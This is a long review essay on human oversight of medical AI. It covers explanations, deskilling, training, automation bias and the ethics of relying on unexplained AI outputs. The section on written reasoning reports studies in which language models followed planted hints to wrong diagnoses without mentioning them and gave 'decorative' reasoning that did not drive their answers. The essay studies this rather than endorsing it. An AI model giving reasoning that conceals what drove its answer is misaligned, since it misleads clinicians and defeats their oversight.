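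Explanations may not do much for algorithm aversion either. Ud Din and colleagues describe a trial in a working emergency department where 45 physicians saw an accurate AI's predictions with heat maps and did not change their diagnoses. In another study, 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans improved from 82.5% to 87.7% with the AI's predictions. Adding heat maps raised this to 88.5%, but the gain was not statistically significant.

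There is some evidence that explanations help. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes a study in which explanations improved clinicians' overall score for agreeing with correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones, though this score can rise even if clinicians get no better at rejecting incorrect ones. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* tested software that suggests genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. Participants' confidence fell slightly more with explanations than without when the AI was wrong, and rose more when it was right. A good explanation should have this effect, but the differences were too uncertain to show that it was real.

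Many of these studies are also too small to settle the question. Of the 51 in the review, 33 involved ten or fewer clinicians.

### Comparing the image with known cases

Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024), in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, tried to give physicians a way to check the AI's diagnosis. If the AI diagnoses a collapsed lung, the screen also shows four X-rays on which physicians have confirmed a collapsed lung. The physician then decides whether the new X-ray looks like those four, which doesn't require knowing how the AI chose its diagnosis.

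The researchers tested this on 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists. Each physician diagnosed 12 chest X-rays, three with each kind of support in the table. The AI was right on two-thirds of the X-rays, so the last column gives those cases twice the weight.

| Support | Accuracy when AI was right | Accuracy when AI was wrong | Accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% | 38% |
| AI diagnosis | 64% | 27% | 52% |
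| AI diagnosis and heat map | 65% | 25% | 52% |
| AI diagnosis and example X-rays | 69% | 27% | 55% |

Example X-rays did not help physicians correct the AI's errors. The examples may have helped physicians accept its correct diagnoses, but the five-point advantage over showing only the diagnosis is well within the margin of error. The AI alone scored 67%, which was higher than physicians scored with any kind of support.

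One reason may be that the X-rays the AI got wrong were hard, since physicians without AI diagnosed only 24% of them correctly. Another is that the examples illustrated only the AI's own diagnosis. A physician might see that her patient's X-ray doesn't resemble four examples of collapsed lungs and still not know what it does show. Examples of the main alternatives might help more, though Solomon and colleagues did not test that.

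The method did look promising for physicians with low confidence in their diagnosis. They were right about 30% of the time with the examples, compared with 15% with the AI's diagnosis alone and 10% with heat maps.

### Learning which explanations to trust

The physicians in that study had only 12 cases to get used to the AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that most experiments give people no chance to learn when an AI is reliable. They re-analysed the 370 results that Vaccaro and colleagues had collected on people working with AI in medicine and many other fields. A typical study had 30 cases in a single session, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were correct.

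When people received explanations but no feedback, they and the AI together did worse than whichever was better alone (g = −0.31). When they received both, the combination did better (g = 0.30), though the plausible range includes zero. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

This suggests that people can learn how much to rely on an explanation by seeing how often the AI turns out to be right. For example, a radiologist might notice over many cases that the AI is usually wrong when its heat map marks the border of the scan, even if she never saw anything abnormal in the marked regions. But software could count the same pattern over far more cases than she will ever see.

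The evidence for this is weak. Only ten of the 74 papers included feedback, and just 24 of the 370 results came from people who had both feedback and explanations. No experiment compared people who received feedback with otherwise similar people who did not, so other differences between the studies may explain the result.

Clinicians would also have trouble getting the feedback. In an experiment, the correct answer can appear seconds after each decision, but clinicians may wait more than a year to learn that a flag on a normal-looking pancreas was right. A hospital could avoid the delay by having clinicians practise on old cases with known outcomes.

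### Can an explanation justify a decision about one patient?

These results mostly fit what Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (2021), that current explanation methods are unlikely to make AI's decisions about individual patients transparent or less biased.

A heat map shows which part of an image the AI used, but not what it found there. A clinician who sees red over a patch of lung may assume the AI responded to the cloudiness she would have looked for, when it may have responded to something else. Explanations can also be wrong. Most are approximations that a second procedure calculates from the AI, and a method that is usually accurate may fail for the patient in front of her, so she has to check the explanation as well as the AI's answer. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to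 Be Right?*, adds that a clinician can know which part of an image an AI used and still not know how far to trust its answer.

Ghassemi thinks explanations are better used to audit a system, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*. A developer who examined a thousand heat maps and found that many centred on bone could discover the bias that clinicians missed in the Jabbour trial.

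In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (2025), Cinà, Röber and colleagues accept some of these concerns but argue that testing an AI on patients cannot replace explanations, because an AI that did well in a trial may still err on a patient unlike those it was tested on, and an explanation might reveal the error at the bedside. The Jabbour trial tested almost exactly that situation, and the explanations don't seem to have helped most clinicians.

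The stronger reply is to build models that need no separate explanation. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* distinguishes explanations added afterwards to a black box from interpretable models, whose workings are open and fixed in advance for every patient. An interpretable thyroid model might classify a nodule as solid, jagged at the border and taller than it is wide, then add a known number of points for each finding. The endocrinologist could check each finding on the ultrasound and redo the sum. If the model had misclassified a cyst as a solid nodule, she would know which step was wrong and how much it changed the result.

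An interpretable model could be the better choice even if it were less accurate alone. Suppose a black box is right 94% of the time, and the clinician reviewing it corrects 40% of its errors and overrides 5% of its right answers. Final accuracy is about 92%. Now suppose an interpretable model is right only 90% of the time, but because the clinician can follow its reasoning, she corrects 60% of its errors and overrides 1% of its right answers. Final accuracy is about 95%, which is higher than the black box achieves with or without her.

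These numbers are invented, and the result depends on her becoming much better at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones. If she reviewed the interpretable model's answers no better than the black box's, final accuracy would be just under 90%. The approach also works only for diseases with signs that clinicians can recognise. REDMOD would miss many of the cancers it now finds if it were limited to visible signs. Whether clinicians need an explanation at all before relying on an accurate AI is a separate philosophical question.

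### Does written reasoning show what drove the answer?

Written explanations seem more promising than heat maps because they give reasons in medical terms. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases with CT or MRI images. Some worked without AI, while others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with almost no explanation, its diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, or its ranked list of five possible diagnoses. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning scored 12 points higher than those without AI and seven points higher than those who saw a diagnosis with almost no explanation.

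In the study by Spitzer and colleagues, seeing the model's reasoning helped radiologists mostly by leading them to accept correct diagnoses. When the model was right, they followed it in 91% to 94% of readings with the reasoning and 81% to 90% without. When it was wrong, they followed it in 30% of readings with the reasoning and 25% to 31% with the diagnosis alone. These figures give little support for the study's conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists spot the model's errors. The model was also right more often when it had to write out its reasoning, 80% of the time compared with 75%.

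When the model was wrong, radiologists did worst with the ranked list, following its first suggestion in 63% to 80% of readings. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named diagnoses can look like a complete set, so radiologists stop considering others.

Even a convincing explanation may not be faithful, meaning that it may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tested the faithfulness of explanations from ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical exam questions. They took the evidence for one reasoning step at a time out of the question and asked the model again. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer.

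That figure is weaker evidence than it looks. If a patient's fever, cough and X-ray all point to pneumonia, a doctor who used all three would still diagnose pneumonia if any one of them were missing.

In a second test, whose results are harder to explain away, the researchers added a hint that a particular wrong option was correct. The models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their reasoning, while Claude mentioned it in about half of cases. In a clinic, the hint could be a mistaken diagnosis in a referral letter, which the model might repeat without mentioning the letter.

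In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) ran a similar removal test on six models, most of them smaller. Removing a clinical concept that the model had cited changed its answer 23% of the time. Pairs of models agreed on 81% of answers but shared only about 9% of the concepts they cited. Two models that give a clinician the same diagnosis may therefore have reached it for different reasons.

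The cited concepts mattered less often when the answer was correct (21%) than when it was wrong (40%). Bolla and colleagues suggest that models may reach correct answers through shortcuts and justify them afterwards. But easy questions probably also contain more clues to the same answer, so losing one matters less.

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, also changed the facts in medical questions. For example, they asked Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, then changed "acute" to "chronic". The model still wrote about acute mountain sickness and gave the same answer. Across 11 openly available models, the reasoning did not mention the change and the answer stayed the same in 73% of such tests. Deleting or altering steps in the reasoning had almost no effect on accuracy. Most of these models are small or old, so the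 exact rates may not apply to the best current ones.

Xu and colleagues call such reasoning "decorative", meaning that it did not drive the answer. They point out that it could still help a reader check the answer. A clinician can't tell whether reasoning is decorative by reading it. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) explains that this requires changing the inputs or the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes.

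A clinician can still check what a model's explanation says about the patient. If the model suggests lupus and cites a rash, a blood test and an earlier diagnosis, she can confirm all three, and they support lupus whether or not the model based its answer on them. But if it cites a faint change in the texture of a pancreas that looks normal to her, she can't confirm the change, even if the model did base its answer on it.

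## How much technical understanding does oversight need?

Even if an explanation doesn't reveal whether a particular output is right, a clinician might judge that output better if she knew more about the AI in general. She could learn how the model computes its answers, how its developers trained and tested it, or how often it is wrong on patients like hers. She also has to know the medicine. These kinds of knowledge help with different decisions, so a course on one of them may not help with the decision she faces.

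### A box around a patch of bowel

During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for polyps, some of which can turn into cancer. Detection software analyses the video as she goes and draws a box around anything that resembles a polyp. In patients with ulcerative colitis, which inflames the bowel lining, precancerous patches can be flat and hard to tell from inflammation. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a trial of the detection software GI Genius, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) warn that its training images may not have prepared it for these patches.

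The software draws a box around a reddened patch that looks to the endoscopist like ordinary inflammation. She has to decide whether to take a biopsy.

A clinician who understands how the model computes knows that a neural network scores parts of the picture for their likeness to the polyps in its training images, and draws a box when a score passes a threshold. So the box means "looks like a polyp", not "precancerous", and the score doesn't reflect the patient's colitis. This knowledge helps her only a little with the biopsy decision, because she can't work out from it how often such boxes are right. It would be more useful to an engineer trying to find out why the software has drawn more boxes since the hospital replaced its cameras.

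If she knows how the developers trained and tested the software, including that they tested it on nobody with colitis, she can tell that its published accuracy doesn't apply to this patient. Its accuracy here is unknown, though not necessarily low. This matters most for the patches without a box, because she might otherwise be reassured by an empty screen. The same knowledge would help a hospital decide whether to use the software for colitis patients at all.

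She needs the software's record on patients like this one to know how much to trust the box. Suppose the hospital has biopsied 500 suspicious patches in colitis patients and found that 25 (5%) were precancerous. The table compares two invented records. In one, the software does as well in colitis as on ordinary polyps, boxing 90% of the precancerous patches and 10% of the harmless ones. In the other, it boxes 60% of the precancerous patches and 40% of the harmless ones.

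| Software's record in colitis | Chance of precancer with a box | Chance of precancer without a box |
|---|---|---|
| As good as on ordinary polyps | 32% | 0.6% |
| Much worse | 7% | 3.4% |

If the software has the worse record, its box barely changes her starting estimate of 5%, and she should decide about the biopsy almost as if the software were off. If she knew only that the test data left out colitis, she couldn't tell which row applied.

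Results for real groups of patients can differ this much. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, describe a trial in 12 English hospitals where AI raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma, a common kind of precancerous polyp, from 48.4% to 56.6%. Another trial included only people with Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that greatly increases the risk of bowel cancer. Endoscopists in that trial found an average of 0.64 adenomas per colonoscopy both with and without the AI. They may already examine these patients so carefully that the AI finds few adenomas they would have missed. An endoscopist who had read only about the English trial would expect too much from the AI in a Lynch patient.

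Her medical knowledge matters most when nobody has measured the AI's performance. She knows that long-standing colitis raises the risk of cancer, that a biopsy of a small patch is quick and usually safe, and that missing a precancerous one could be fatal. So she would probably take the biopsy in either row of the table, or without the table. Specialists in other fields also need both medical and technical knowledge. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD*, a case study of software that reads prostate MRI scans, says overseers should understand both the AI and how a hospital performs and uses those scans. If the image is poor or the output doesn't fit it, the user should pass the case to a radiologist and record why.

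### What to teach clinicians about an AI

Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, propose that clinicians using AI for image analysis should at least know the system's validated performance, its known failure modes and the kinds of people in its training data, so that they can judge when its output is reliable for a particular patient. They don't ask clinicians to know the network's internals, which are often least transparent in this kind of software.

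They adapt the list for other tools. If software calculates a treatment's benefit, she should know which inputs are estimates and whether the result assumes the patient takes every dose. If a language model summarises a consultation, she should know what it may have left out.

A list of failure modes should also include errors that the AI and the clinician are likely to share. Omeljančiuk and colleagues cite an estimate by Rosenbacke and colleagues that 5% to 30% of clinical decisions are affected by "false confirmation", in which the AI agrees with a clinician's mistaken first impression and she looks no further. The figure depends on how accurate the clinician and the AI are. When the endoscopist sees only inflammation and the software draws no box, their agreement is much weaker evidence that they haven't missed anything if both tend to miss flat patches.

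There is a case for teaching clinicians more than this, because a record describes past patients, and someone who understands the mechanism may foresee a failure before anyone has counted it. For example, endoscopists sometimes spray dye onto the bowel of a colitis patient to make flat patches stand out. An endoscopist who knows that the network learned from pictures without dye has a reason to distrust the boxes it draws the first time she uses dye. A radiologist who knows that REDMOD measures texture would be wary of its flags after her hospital changed how its scanner smooths images. And a physician who understands that a language model builds its answer from everything in the prompt could guess that pasting in her own diagnosis will bias the model's second opinion, an effect Everett and Lopez found.

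Clinicians may also need to know more as software begins to act on its own. *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* (2026) considers systems that carry out several steps of a task, such as ordering a test and booking the follow-up. A clinician overseeing such a system may have to know what it has already done, what it will do next and when it should stop and ask. She could judge its diagnosis perfectly and still be too late to stop it from cancelling the patient's scan.

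Some evidence suggests that oversight suffers when clinicians don't understand the technology. Van Voorst's *Challenges and Limitations of Human Oversight in Ethical Artificial Intelligence Implementation* drew on roundtables with 121 clinicians and 35 ethicists and engineers, and concluded that oversight deteriorates when clinicians lack digital literacy. But roundtables record what people say about their work, not how many of the AI's errors they catch. Digital literacy also covers much more than how a network computes.

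Clinicians can probably get most of the benefit of deeper technical knowledge from simple rules. One specialist in the department could work out that dye may confuse the software, test it on stored videos, and tell everyone else to ignore the boxes when they use dye. The test is needed because understanding how the software works can only suggest a problem, and the software might cope with dye. A 20-hour course for 200 clinicians would take 4,000 hours, more than two years of one doctor's working time. For image software, the minimum that Omeljančiuk and colleagues propose seems about right for most clinicians, as long as a few people in each hospital know much more. But their proposal rests on ethical argument, and they did not test whether clinicians who have this information catch more errors.

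### A 20-hour course and three planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues) reports a randomized trial in Pakistan of 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as ordinary reference sources. The researchers offered half the physicians correct recommendations for all six cases and, for the other half, planted errors in three of the six.

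Three physicians scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps without knowing which group each answer came from. The average score was 84.9% with correct recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed set. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 8 to 20. Physicians who were offered only correct recommendations put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those offered the flawed set.

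These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the second group's cases came with correct advice. If that group also got 90.5% right on those three cases, it would have got only about 62% right on the other three. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT's advice, so the drop was presumably larger among those who did.

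The course therefore did not make physicians immune to the AI's errors. It may still have helped. All 44 physicians had taken it, so nobody knows whether untrained colleagues would have scored lower than 62% on the three flawed cases.

The trial also had no group working without AI, which makes it harder to tell how much harm the errors did. If physicians would have diagnosed 62% of those three cases correctly on their own, the flawed recommendations did them no harm on average, and the gap between the groups came from correct recommendations helping the other group. If they would have diagnosed 80% correctly, the errors lowered their accuracy by 18 points. Qazi and colleagues attribute the gap to automation bias, which other experiments make likely, but their trial can't show how much of the gap that bias explains.

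To measure what a course achieves, researchers would have to randomly assign physicians to take it or not, then give everyone the same mixture of right and wrong advice. They would need to score both kinds of case, because the course might just make physicians more suspicious of all advice.

Hospitals could use a similar test on their own staff. *From model failure to system harm* (2026) recommends testing users before a hospital deploys a system, to see how they respond when its advice is incorrect and when its recommendation is deliberately withheld. The second check would show whether an endoscopist still finds a polyp when the software draws no box around it. Clinicians could also learn from these cases if they saw the answers afterwards, because feedback seems to help people decide when to rely on an AI.

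### Time, authority and the ability to act

The physicians in Pakistan had about 12 minutes for each case and were free to ignore ChatGPT. Many clinicians have less time and less freedom. According to van de Sande's commentary, which Duke Health summarises, meaningful oversight requires not only knowledge but also time, authority and the practical ability to intervene. Other writers call these four conditions epistemic capacity, cognitive space, decisional authority and intervention effectiveness.

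To correct an AI's error, a clinician usually needs the knowledge to recognise it, time to examine the case, freedom to override the AI, and a chance to act before it is too late to change the patient's care. Suppose an endoscopist knows enough to recognise 60% of the AI's errors when she examines the case properly, and has time to do that in half of her cases. When she spots an error, she feels free to override the AI 80% of the time, and 90% of her overrides come soon enough to change the patient's care. If these chances are independent, she corrects 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 22%, of the AI's errors. Training that enabled her to recognise every error in the cases she examined properly would raise this to 36%. Giving her time to examine every case properly, without further training, would raise it to 43%.

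These figures are invented, and in another clinic a lack of knowledge could be what limits her. But they show how a hospital could pay for a good course and see little change.

Clinicians can lack authority in practice even if a policy grants it. Omeljančiuk and colleagues describe software that moves on to the next case when the clinician accepts a finding but requires a written justification when she disagrees. Under EU law, overseers should be aware of their tendency to rely too much on AI, but the researchers write that "awareness, however, is not protection" if accepting the output is always the easiest option. They want disagreeing with an output to be as easy as accepting it. If the software required a short reason in both cases, or in neither, disagreeing would no longer take extra work.

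A clinician's ability to intervene depends on what the AI's decision has already led to. An endoscopist who suspects a lesion that the AI hasn't flagged can biopsy it immediately. A radiologist may not see a scan that software has wrongly sent to the bottom of the queue until the patient has gone home. In *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*, the ability to intervene includes being able to suspend or reverse both an AI's decision and its consequences.

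Most of these conditions are outside an individual clinician's control. Van de Sande and his co-authors offer a framework that covers a system from purchase to retirement, and Duke Health says that oversight should not be "left to individual vigilance". *Beyond Automation* (2026) calls AI literacy "necessary but insufficient" and asks healthcare organisations for time, authority and a route for passing on doubtful cases. A hospital could check some of this before it buys a system, for example by timing a proper review and multiplying by the expected number of cases. If a review takes two minutes and the software produces 300 outputs a day, reviewing them all would take ten hours of staff time each day.

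### Does using AI erode medical skill?

Routine use of AI might reduce clinicians' medical skill. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* (2026) defines deskilling as the loss of competence a clinician already had, because automation leaves her with less independent practice. In a 2026 survey of US health-care workers, reported in *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), 77% of physicians were worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI.

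The most direct evidence comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), a study of 19 endoscopists at four colonoscopy centres in Poland. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Late in 2021, the centres introduced polyp-detection software that came on automatically on some days and was off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done on AI-free days in the three months after.

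The outcome measured was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma or cancer. Patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. The rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Budzyń and colleagues could not randomize endoscopists to use AI or not, so something else may have changed between the two periods. The later patients were a little younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. Adjusting for age and sex made little difference. A heavier workload is harder to rule out. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the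 later period, including those with AI, compared with 795 before. The endoscopists may have hurried, but the researchers had no data on how long they spent looking.

The results with AI are another reason for doubt. Endoscopists using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. In a separate trial, the same software raised the detection rate by about 20% in relative terms, so if patients and skill had stayed the same, the rate with AI should have been about 34%. Deskilling could explain the shortfall, since the software can mark only what the endoscopist brings into view, but so could busier schedules or patients with fewer adenomas, which would lower the rate with or without AI.

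The centre with the highest starting rate had the biggest fall, from 39.7% to about 28%. Some of that fall may be regression to the mean, in which an unusually high result tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. The average number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, hardly changed.

If the fall does reflect deskilling, it also weakens some of the evidence for the software. Trials of AI in colonoscopy usually compare endoscopists using the AI with the same endoscopists working without it. If using the AI makes them worse at unassisted colonoscopy, the AI will look better than it would in a comparison with endoscopists who had never used it.

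In its search, *Augmentation or erosion?* (October 2026) found direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI only in the Polish study, which it called an early signal. The trial by Pedersen and colleagues (June 2026) found no such loss of skill. Thirteen endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics did 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of GI Genius. The outcome was the share of colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

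| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the inexperienced endoscopists while they had it. Their detection rate after they stopped using it looks higher than at the start, mainly because those who had found more polyps from the beginning did a larger share of the colonoscopies in that phase. Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change once they allowed for differences between endoscopists. The experienced endoscopists showed no significant change in any phase.

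The two studies don't contradict each other, because the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may wear off once the software is gone, which would fit a loss of effort better than a loss of skill. An endoscopist who expects the software to draw a box may search less thoroughly, even though she still knows what a flat adenoma looks like. In another experiment, endoscopists moved their eyes less when they used AI.

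The Norwegian trial also does not rule out a real loss. For the experienced endoscopists, its confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, almost as large as the Polish one. Three of the six found polyps less often after using AI than before, and the other three found them more often. A Japanese-led study by Okumura and colleagues, which Pedersen and colleagues cite, found that detection without AI did not fall after AI was introduced, but other influences over the three years could have hidden a decline.

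Trainees may face a different problem, which Omeljančiuk and colleagues call never-skilling. A doctor who has used AI from the start may never learn to do the task alone. The Norwegian beginners had 17 more months of experience by the last phase, yet their detection rate did not rise significantly. They may already have reached a plateau, or using the software may have given them less practice at noticing things themselves. A comparison with trainees who learned without it could show which explanation is right. Pedersen and colleagues recommend giving trainees and early-career doctors priority for the software because they gain most from it, but these doctors also have the most left to learn.

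### A weaker overseer with the same AI

Suppose an AI reads 1,000 cases and gets 880 right, and its accuracy never changes. A clinician reviews its answers, correcting 40% of the wrong ones and overriding 5% of the right ones. She fixes 48 errors and introduces 44, so her review raises accuracy from 88% to 88.4%. After two years of relying on the AI, she recognises fewer of its mistakes and corrects only 30%. She now fixes 36 errors and still introduces 44, so her review lowers accuracy from 88% to 87.2%.

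A hospital that monitored only the AI would not notice the change in the clinician, because the AI is still as accurate as when it was installed. She would agree with it more often than before, which might look like a sign that the two were working well together. To detect the change, the hospital would have to measure how well she reads without the AI.

She also needs her unaided skill when the software fails or doesn't apply. A sudden increase in her disagreements with the software could be the first warning that an update has made it less accurate, but only if she still forms her own view. During an outage, she has to do the whole job. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Eric Poon, chief health information officer at Duke Health, who said at an event, "When the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable."

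Deskilling matters less for findings that no clinician could ever see, such as REDMOD's texture patterns, because radiologists never had the skill to read them. But a radiologist can still lose the ability to spot a visible tumour on the same scan, including one the software has missed.

Having clinicians work regularly without AI may not be enough, because the Polish endoscopists already did this and their detection fell on the days they worked without it. If they were only making less effort, measuring each endoscopist's unaided detection rate and showing it to her might help more than practice alone. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomized crossover trials, in which each endoscopist would work for a time with AI and for a time without it, and for research on ways to keep clinicians thinking for themselves.

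Some doctors think the loss may not matter in the long run. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon at the MetroHealth System, recalled at the same event that he used to worry about colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery because they didn't know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he said, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without opening it.

Surgeons could let some of that skill go because better technology had taken over the emergencies that required it. The same could happen with reading scans or finding polyps, if software becomes reliable enough that nobody depends on a clinician to catch its misses. Until then, a hospital that relies on a clinician's review needs her to keep those skills. The endoscopist with the colitis patient still has to recognise a suspicious patch herself, because the software may not mark it.

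## Can a clinician be justified in relying on a result they cannot check?

Even a skilled clinician with time to spare will see some outputs that she cannot check. If REDMOD flags a pancreas that looks normal to every radiologist, her only evidence may be how often such flags have been right. Philosophers disagree about whether that track record is a good enough reason to rely on the AI, and about what she should do when her own judgement conflicts with it.

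### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that doctors already rely on many things they cannot explain. Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2025) disagree with him in *Epistemic authority and medical AI*, but they repeat his example of lithium, which psychiatrists prescribe to stabilise mood although nobody is sure why it works. Doctors also gave patients aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain.

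London contrasts medicine with structural engineering. An engineer can explain why a bridge will stand, because she knows the materials and can calculate the forces on them. Doctors understand the body much less well, and a plausible explanation can mislead them. Surgeons used to remove the chest muscles along with a cancerous breast, on the theory that taking more tissue would stop the cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was wrong.

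London concludes that evidence of how well something works is a better reason to rely on it than an account of how it works. If a hospital rejects an AI that finds 90 of every 100 cancers in favour of an explainable one that finds 80, it misses ten more cancers for every 100. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) defend interpretable models against that charge. Such models could lead to more accurate diagnoses overall if clinicians corrected more of their errors.

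London's argument covers only the exact task the AI was tested on. One pneumonia model predicted that patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. The prediction was accurate because doctors usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where treatment saved many of them. The model could predict deaths under existing care, but a hospital that used it to decide who needed intensive care might have denied it to some of the patients in most danger.

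Drugs and software also differ in ways that weaken the comparison. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, point out that aspirin's mechanism stays the same over time, while many algorithms change as they take in new data. A trial of last year's version is therefore weaker evidence about this year's. A psychiatrist can see whether lithium is helping and stop it if it isn't, but a radiologist gets no such quick feedback on a REDMOD flag.

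### What a good record justifies

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a more general theory they call computational reliabilism. It holds that a physician is justified in believing an AI's output if the AI is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. Their example is dose-AI, an imaginary system that calculates chemotherapy doses. A physician who cannot follow the calculation may still trust the dose if dose-AI is reliable.

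A run of correct answers does not prove that a program is reliable, because it might be luck. A program that guessed at ten yes-or-no diagnoses would have one chance in 1,024 of getting them all right. If 1,000 such programs were tested, at least one would probably get all ten right, and its next ten answers would still be guesses.

Durán and Jongsma look for four signs of reliability. The first is that developers have compared the system's results with known solutions and experimental data. The second is that they have checked whether its results reflect real features of the problem or only a quirk of the model. The third is the history of successes and failures in building and using such systems, and the fourth is the judgement of experts. Reliability can also vary from place to place. Durán and Jongsma note that IBM's cancer-treatment software, Watson for Oncology, was not equally reliable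 in New York and Copenhagen.

Durán and Jongsma don't require the physician to understand the algorithm, partly because a program that explains an opaque AI may be just as opaque. But they also write that transparency is "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing reliability, an inconsistency that Véliz and colleagues notice, and the theory works better without that sentence.

However, "reliable" needs a more careful definition than the theory provides. REDMOD gives correct results most of the time, yet in the earlier example of 10,000 scans, a doctor who believed its flags would be wrong about 94% of the flagged patients. Its record justifies only the belief that a flagged patient's risk has risen to about 6%. That could justify another scan, but not surgery.

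Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, call an expert's track record a "global argument" that does not apply to a specific disagreement. An AI may be right in 95% of cases, but the doctor still doesn't know whether this patient is among the other 5%.

Averages are still relevant to individual patients. A doctor who prescribes a blood-pressure drug relies on average results from a trial, and one who trusts a colleague's reading relies on how often the colleague has been right. If nothing a clinician knows sets her patient apart from the patients in the test, the average is her best estimate. She will be wrong about one such patient in 20, but ignoring the average would not help her identify that patient.

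The objection is much stronger when the patient does differ from those in the test, like the colitis patient whose disease was missing from the software's test data. Sometimes nobody treating the patient will know about the difference. Véliz and colleagues imagine an AI that has learned to read doubtful scans as serious cancer when the patient lives near a toxic factory. If the factory closes and the risk disappears, the AI may go on overdiagnosing people from that area. Doctors might not notice, because a patient who has had a harmless tumour removed looks just like one whom surgery has cured of cancer. Véliz and colleagues think only randomized trials could reveal this overtreatment.

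### When the clinician and the AI disagree

The question is hardest when the clinician has reached a different diagnosis. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, discuss a case that Grote and Berens described in 2020. A dermatologist is 80% confident that a patient has one skin disease, and an AI is about equally confident that the patient has another. Grote and Berens ask whether she should wake her superior.

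She can't rely on comparing the two figures, because either may be inaccurate. Neural networks are often overconfident, and a person who feels 80% sure may not be right 80% of the time. Grote and Berens think it would be reasonable to defer to the AI, especially for a novice, because it probably learned from the opinions of several experts. But they also think the AI's opacity leaves the dermatologist without a proper way to judge how much to defer to it. *The Deception of Certainty* compares cases like this to a puzzle in which a novice must choose between two experts who contradict each other, but the dermatologist's position is more awkward than the novice's because she is one of the two experts.

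Bjerring and Busch, whom Pozzi and colleagues cite, hold that a doctor's obligations as a knower require her to defer whenever an AI has the better record, although they worry about what this does to patient-centred care. Pozzi and colleagues reply that claims of AI superiority are often inflated. That reply is now weaker for some tasks, such as reading lung slides, where PulmoFoundation did far better than unaided pathologists. Pozzi and colleagues also argue, more convincingly, that an AI's record shows how well it does with the information it receives, and the doctor may have more information.

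Another rule treats the AI as a peer, whose disagreement should make the clinician less sure of her own view. One way to combine their estimates, described in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, is to add the two sets of probabilities and rescale them to total 100%. If the clinician's estimates are 70% pneumonia, 20% heart failure and 10% a clot, and the AI's are 10%, 80% and 10%, the combined estimates are 40%, 50% and 10%. Heart failure narrowly becomes the leading diagnosis.

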